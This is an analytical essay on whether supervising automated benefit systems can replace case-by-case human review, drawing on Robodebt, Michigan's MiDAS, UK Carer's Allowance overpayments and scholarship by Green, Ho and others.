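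The government had many chances to stop Robodebt earlier. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the scheme continued even though a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases. Those rulings helped the people who won but didn't change how the department calculated everyone else's debts. An audit of approvals has the opposite weakness, since it can improve the system without helping most of the people affected. An agency needs a way to use successful appeals to change the system and audit findings to correct individual cases.

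A random audit of the debts could have exposed the problem early. If officials had obtained payslips for a few hundred people before sending any notices, they would have seen how often averaging produced a false debt.

Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years, Blake reports. The state later reviewed 22,000 cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. The review measured the failure well, but it came too late to prevent the harm.

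### Carer's Allowance

The UK's Carer's Allowance overpayments are closer to the invented agency's problem, because many of the people really had received money they weren't entitled to. The benefit pays £83.30 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In 2025–26, a carer could earn up to £196 a week after certain deductions. A carer who earns a penny more loses the whole week's benefit. If she went over the limit by a penny every week for a year, she would have earned 52 pence too much and would owe £4,331.60.

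DWP had the data to find such cases early, because the tax authority alerts it when a carer's earnings appear too high. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, found that the department examined only about half of these alerts between 2019 and 2024. An algorithm chose those likely to reveal the most overpayment, because the department had financial targets for detecting it. This use of a targeted sample was harmful because the department could meet its targets while debts grew in the cases it didn't examine. One in five carers with paid work had an overpayment detected during those years, and the real share could be considerably higher.

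Some of the supposed overpayments were doubtful. The regulations allow officials to average fluctuating earnings, but guidance from 2020 restricted this so much that staff said it almost never happened. Sayce found the guidance inconsistent with the regulations. The UK probably created some false debts by not averaging earnings when it should have, the opposite of the error that created false debts in Australia. Auditors who follow faulty guidance will confirm its mistakes, so an audit also needs someone to check the guidance against the law.

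The department could also demand too much money back because it looked at one benefit at a time. Many carers also receive Universal Credit, which falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance. If one of these carers was paid the allowance when she wasn't entitled to it, she had probably received too little Universal Credit. But the two computer systems weren't connected, so she could repay the whole debt without getting the money she was owed.

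The government accepted or partly accepted 38 of the review's 40 recommendations. It now plans to check every alert. It is also reassessing overpayments between April 2015 and September 2025, with refunds for some carers, according to DWP's *Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*. Carers can still suddenly lose the whole benefit until 2030–31, when a gradual reduction is due to start, according to Independent Living's *Carer's Allowance cliff edge to end*.

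### Fair rules on recovery

The UK's experience shows why an agency should protect people from unfair debts through rules that apply without a request, rather than rely on officials' discretion to waive the debts. The Department for Work and Pensions can waive an overpayment in very exceptional circumstances, if recovering it would harm the health or welfare of the person or her family. In 2025–26 it received 18 waiver requests for Carer's Allowance debts and approved three, according to *Carer's Allowance*, a parliamentary question and answer (Dixon and Timms, 2026). In early 2025, about 86,900 people had such debts because of their earnings.

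The most important rule is that the agency pays for its own mistakes. If an applicant stated her income correctly and the software misread it, she should not have to repay anything. The same should apply if the agency already had the right information in another database or gave her unclear instructions. Sayce recommended treating overpayments caused by unclear rules as official error, which would mean the agency could not recover them.

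For other mistakes, a time limit on recovering payments would give the agency a reason to check early. If it could recover at most three months of payments from someone who acted honestly, the family wrongly receiving €300 a month would owe no more than €900, even if the agency took 14 months to notice. People who deliberately gave false information would not get this protection, but the agency would have to prove that they did, and a large debt is not proof. In the UK, the size of an overpayment helps to trigger fraud investigations, although earning slightly over the limit can produce a very large overpayment.

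Before demanding repayment, an official should recalculate the benefit for each period from evidence about that period, and subtract from any overpayment what the person should have received in other benefits. The person should see the calculation and have time to respond. These steps would have stopped most debts like the one in the Australian example.

Random audits can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose auditors find 120 of the invented agency's 1,200 wrongful approvals. If the agency recovers money only from these people, they end up in debt because they were randomly selected, while the other 1,080 keep the money. People who know this will also be reluctant to help the auditors. When the random sample reveals an honest mistake, the agency should therefore correct only future payments, after an official has reviewed the case. If someone was underpaid, it should pay all the arrears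 and look for others with the same problem.

The objection is that public money should go only where the law intends. Under the UK's guidance on public spending, public bodies should in principle pursue every overpayment, however it arose, within legal and practical limits. An agency may therefore need legislation before it can promise not to pursue overpayments. The promise would cost little. If each of the 120 people had received €1,000 too much, the agency would give up at most €120,000, compared with the €300,000 it would spend on examining 6,000 files at €50 each. With a sample of 600, it would give up about €12,000.

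## Whether supervising the system can replace reviewing each decision

An agency that audits well knows its error rate, can correct common mistakes, and can stop the system when its evidence gets too old. But the invented agency still pays 60,000 people a year without anyone considering their applications. People who disagree about whether that is acceptable often want different things from oversight. Supervision might be enough to keep people in control of the software and to keep mistakes rare, but it can't replace individual review if the agency owes every applicant a person's attention.

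### Control without a person at each decision

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define control by two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system, understands it, and can answer for what it does.

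Neither condition requires a person to approve each output, which suggests an argument for supervision:

1. People have meaningful control over a system if it responds to the right reasons and somebody can answer for it.
2. Approval software can do the first, and its supervisor the second, without anyone reading each application.
3. People can therefore have meaningful control over automatic approvals by supervising the system.

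A low error rate doesn't show that software approves people for the right reasons. Suppose a model has learned that people with one steady employer nearly always qualify. It correctly approves a woman who earns €1,600 a month, but it would also have approved her at €2,600, which is over the limit. The agency can test for this by raising the income in 500 approved files to just above the limit and running them again. If the software still approves 100 of them, it isn't applying the income limit in those cases, even if every original approval was right. The agency can also change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as nationality, and check that the result stays the same.

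A system can also respond reliably to the wrong aims. Robodebt served the Australian government's aim of recovering money, and a South African judge found that the relief grant's online system was meant to exclude people. The tracking condition rules out such systems only if somebody first decides which reasons are morally relevant, and auditing a system cannot settle that question.

The official who signs the threshold decision is the obvious candidate for tracing, but she must also understand what she signed. The Wisconsin official who claimed that the AI had taught itself all the rules and made no mistakes would be easy to identify, but that claim shows a poor understanding of the system.

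Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account in the debate about autonomous weapons and then began to apply it to self-driving cars. Such machines often have to act before anyone could approve the action, whereas a benefits agency usually has weeks. Their account gives good reason to think that control is possible without reviewing each case, but it doesn't show that an agency may skip the review when it has time for one.

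### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues offer a reason to skip it in some cases. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's benefits without due process, meaning a fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. To decide how much procedure is due, courts weigh three factors from that case:

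- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the current procedure wrongly deprives people of something, and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

An agency can't weigh the second factor if it has never measured its mistakes. Ho and colleagues conclude that adopting untested software probably violates due process, and that the agency should compare the software with its own staff rather than with a vendor's promises. Staff decisions aren't automatically a reliable standard, since barely half of US states meet the federal quality guidelines for decisions on unemployment claims.

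To illustrate the comparison, suppose caseworkers at the hypothetical agency reviewed all 60,000 high-scoring applications, caught 70% of the wrongful approvals, and wrongly refused 2% of the eligible applicants.

| | Automatic approval | Review of all 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals | 1,200 | 360 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 1,176 |
| All mistakes | 1,200 | 1,536 |
| Cost of review | €0 | €3 million |

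Under these assumptions, review adds more mistakes than it removes. It would reduce the total only if caseworkers wrongly refused fewer than about 1.4% of eligible people. The kind of mistake also matters because the second factor concerns depriving people of something, which wrongful refusals do far more directly than wrongful approvals. The table leaves out awards that are too low, which a careful reviewer might catch.

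Two lawsuits that Ho and colleagues discuss show that neither software nor staff guarantees a fair procedure. A Michigan state court found that the unemployment agency's use of untested automated decisions violated the state constitution. Missouri's food aid agency still relied on staff, but it had so few that many applicants couldn't get the required interview, and it refused them for not having one. A federal court ordered the agency to report how long callers waited and what share of its refusals was due to missed interviews.

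Evaluating people and software together is feasible but easy to do badly. In 1989 the US tax agency, the IRS, tested software that guided its telephone staff through questions to ask taxpayers. Early results suggested that accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. Government auditors then found that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until there was more testing.

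Ho and colleagues want civil servants to help design the software, test it, audit random decisions, and remain directly responsible for complex cases and appeals. They reject a final sign-off on every case, which they say can create "the façade of individualized due process without its substance".

One weakness in their argument, which they concede, is that no existing law explicitly requires such an evaluation, so an agency could ignore the idea until a court or legislature adopted it. Wisconsin's experience suggests that this is likely. The state's auditors found that the unemployment department had tested its models at the start but had no proper procedure for monitoring their accuracy, and the department rejected the advice to keep testing. It also had no comparable error rate for its staff, so nobody can tell whether the releases were more or less accurate than staff decisions.

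They also stretch the Department of Labor's rule that software may decide a claim where the facts lead to only one conclusion. They would apply it wherever an evaluation shows that decisions made with AI are more accurate, for example with an error rate of 15% instead of 25%. But a lower error rate doesn't show that the facts of a particular claim lead to only one conclusion, and that claim may be among the 15% decided wrongly.

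Finally, a fair procedure is meant to protect more than accuracy. Ho and colleagues themselves cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's objection that courts had neglected values such as dignity and public trust, and they suggest measuring these values with surveys and focus groups. That may work for a telephone line, but people who have just received money will be satisfied with almost any procedure.

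### The claim to individual consideration

The main argument against relying on supervision is that dignity requires the state to consider someone's particular circumstances before deciding about her. Software applies criteria fixed in advance, so it can't consider circumstances nobody foresaw. On this view, a person should therefore review each case before the decision takes effect.

Green describes the underlying commitment as deeply held, but the scholars he cites disagree about how broadly it should apply. Reuben Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

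Binns' version of the argument has little bearing on an income limit. If the law grants €300 to everyone below the limit, a caseworker who reads the file has no judgment to make. She can check the figures more carefully than the software did, but then the reason for having her review the file is accuracy, and the agency can measure whether her review improves it.

The argument is also weak when an applicant gets everything she asked for. She might reasonably want to know that no official read her application, but it is hard to say what she has lost. A family approved by mistake has a stronger complaint, because a caseworker might have caught the error before they spent the money. But their complaint is about the harm that followed, and they would have no reason to make it if the agency let them keep the money.

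However accurate the system is, supervising it can't replace case-level review when the agency refuses an application, pays less than the applicant asked for, or takes a benefit away. If someone says the agency got her income wrong, an official needs to look at her income, because a system that gets 98% of decisions right may still have got hers wrong.

### Harm that comes before the audit

A second argument for reviewing each decision before it takes effect is that an audit finds a mistake only after it has done harm. The EDPS considers that overseeing a running system may be the most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This supports case-level review only indirectly, because the EDPS means monitoring a system in operation, which needn't involve reading every file. The EDPS also says that it offers no legal interpretation.

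The harm a wrongful approval does before the audit depends largely on the agency's own rules. If the agency corrects only future payments, most of the loss falls on public funds rather than on the family as debt.

Reviewing each approval before it takes effect also harms people by making them wait. If review delayed each of the 60,000 approvals by two weeks, the 58,800 eligible applicants would wait a total of 117,600 weeks. Caseworkers who caught 70% of the 1,200 wrongful approvals would prevent 840, so eligible applicants would wait a combined 140 weeks for each one prevented. That delay could be justified for a disability pension, where a wrongful approval could leave the recipient with a large debt, but hardly for a €100 heating grant.

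### Who answers for a mistake

Supervision also spreads responsibility among many people. If the system makes a mistake, the vendor who built the model, the analyst who tested it, the official who chose the threshold and the auditor whose sample didn't include the mistake can each blame the others. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes this danger as a responsibility gap, a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

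Having a person review each decision doesn't reliably make oversight meaningful. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect match from facial recognition software. All three companies behind the software blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. In Green's view, the investigators mainly gave the chief and the companies someone to blame, though the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to use a technology known to be inaccurate for Black faces.

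With automatic approval, no person makes each decision, which could make it easier to hold senior officials responsible, provided that the agency names one. Even a named official may not be legally liable. In a federal case over Michigan's fraud system, an appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune because they hadn't violated clearly established law. Besides naming an official, the agency itself should therefore have to explain the decision, pay any arrears and bear the cost of its mistakes, whoever made them.

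### Green's objection to both sides

Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that people can't do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the promise of oversight then makes bad systems look safe.

Green cites police in London who trusted matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as they should have. American judges did depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the software recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also doubts the value of a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, because people have to know about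 the right and can use it only after the harm has happened.

Green's example of the second flaw is a Wisconsin criminal case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis' sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. He argues that if the court didn't trust the score, it should have kept it out of the courtroom.

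Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, so his evidence mostly counts against reviewing individual cases. But he would not let an agency rely on people supervising the system either until it had justified using the algorithm at all.

### What Green would require

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a public report that justifies the algorithm. Green considers some uses, such as predictive policing, unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency has to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

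| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software decides mainly or alone | People decide, with software only if research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

If people and software are to work together, the agency must also show by experiment that the people improve the result. Green would test this first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. Until the agency has such evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight doesn't work.

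In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green bases this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a discussion at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them.

Automatic approval of a food benefit with a simple income limit could pass this test. Green warns that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse. But his definition of trustworthy requires openness about the source code, the training data and how the developers built the system. An agency that keeps its detailed rules secret to prevent fraud would fail the test. It could let the elected body inspect the rules in private, but this would only partly solve the problem because Green wants public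 scrutiny.

### Objections to his proposal

Green's evidence doesn't fit a threshold system very well. The police and judges he describes saw the software's output before they decided, but caseworkers who read a deferred file, or one from a redirected sample, don't have to see any recommendation. The evidence on reviewers is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, and later experiments with Dutch officials found no automation bias. A fairer conclusion is that oversight often fails and that an agency has to test whether its own works.

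Ho and colleagues raise a practical worry about any demanding approval process. If every use of AI needs an exhaustive study first, agencies may keep procedures as bad as Missouri's, which nobody has to justify. They would let agencies run small pilots with staff as a fallback, measure the staff's accuracy at the same time, and put more weight on monitoring after launch. Green anticipates part of this worry, noting that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms. Hiring more caseworkers would have helped in Missouri only if the state had been willing to pay for them.

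Elected bodies can also approve bad systems. Australia's government expanded Robodebt in several budgets, and the Dutch inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal blamed parliament as well as the government and the courts. These cases don't refute Green, because neither country held the kind of open review he proposes, but they suggest that a vote should add to applicants' individual rights and never replace them.

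A council can't debate and vote on every model update. It could instead approve the types of decision that software may make, an error limit and the rules for recovering money, and require a new vote before the agency changes any of them.

### The view from benefits advocates

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) also begin by asking whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. If it is, they want people to oversee both individual decisions and the system as a whole. At one point they cite Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of what he argues. Elsewhere they accurately describe the limits he found, and they treat oversight as one of several safeguards.

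They have a good reason for wanting both supervision of the system and review of individual decisions. In one of their examples, software regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could correct each case, but it makes more sense for someone with more authority to correct the software. Caseworkers are also badly placed to notice such patterns. If the software misread 300 pay stubs from one employer over a year and 30 caseworkers split them, each would see about ten and might not connect them. A supervisor who saw all 300 could find the cause in an afternoon, but she would never notice a mistake that happened only once, which a caseworker might catch.

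On a plain reading, automatic approval fails their standard, since they want people involved in individual decisions. But the eight kinds of harm they list include cuts, false accusations and delays, and none is a wrongful approval. They also suggest that an agency should consider presuming people qualify when it can't oversee its system in time and decisions are late. For the applicant, this is much the same as automatic approval, and the suggestion implies that a long wait can be worse than an unreviewed approval.

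Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's other demands would affect how the system is supervised more than how many files people read. Benefit recipients would help oversee the system from the planning stage and have formal powers, including at least the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. The agency would pay them without counting the money against their benefits. It would also keep enough staff to make every decision without the software if it failed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect the cost of oversight to offset some of the savings agencies hope for, so a business case that leaves out this cost is unreliable.

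### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Asking what would change someone's mind can show whether a disagreement is about facts or about what the agency owes people. Suppose a trial showed that caseworkers who review high-scoring applications make more mistakes than they prevent. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes, so it would have to call this review ineffective. Ho and colleagues would have no reason to keep it either. But someone who believes that a hardship grant requires human judgement would still want a person to decide it, and would ask for better caseworkers.

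The invented agency could run most of this trial cheaply by redirecting a sample of 6,000 high-scoring applications to caseworkers. Experienced colleagues would then reread every refusal. They would find about 59 wrongful refusals if caseworkers wrongly refused 1% of the eligible applicants, or 118 if they refused 2%. Including the correct refusals, they would reread only 140 to 200 files. The agency would also have to examine a sample of the approvals to find out how many mistakes caseworkers missed.

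The result could settle whether reviewers reduce error for that benefit in that agency. It would not carry over to disability pensions, where the files are harder to assess and the reviewer may have to talk to the applicant. It also would not resolve Green's claim that some systems are unjust even when they work, or show whether an elected body should have to consent.

It also couldn't show whether an agency wrongs someone by paying her in full without reading her application. Reasonable people will disagree about that, but the agency could partly avoid deciding it for everyone by letting applicants choose a decision by a person on the application form, which would state how much longer that would take. If 1% of the 60,000 chose this, it would take caseworkers about 200 hours a year. The choice wouldn't be entirely free, because someone who can't buy food this week can't wait for a caseworker.
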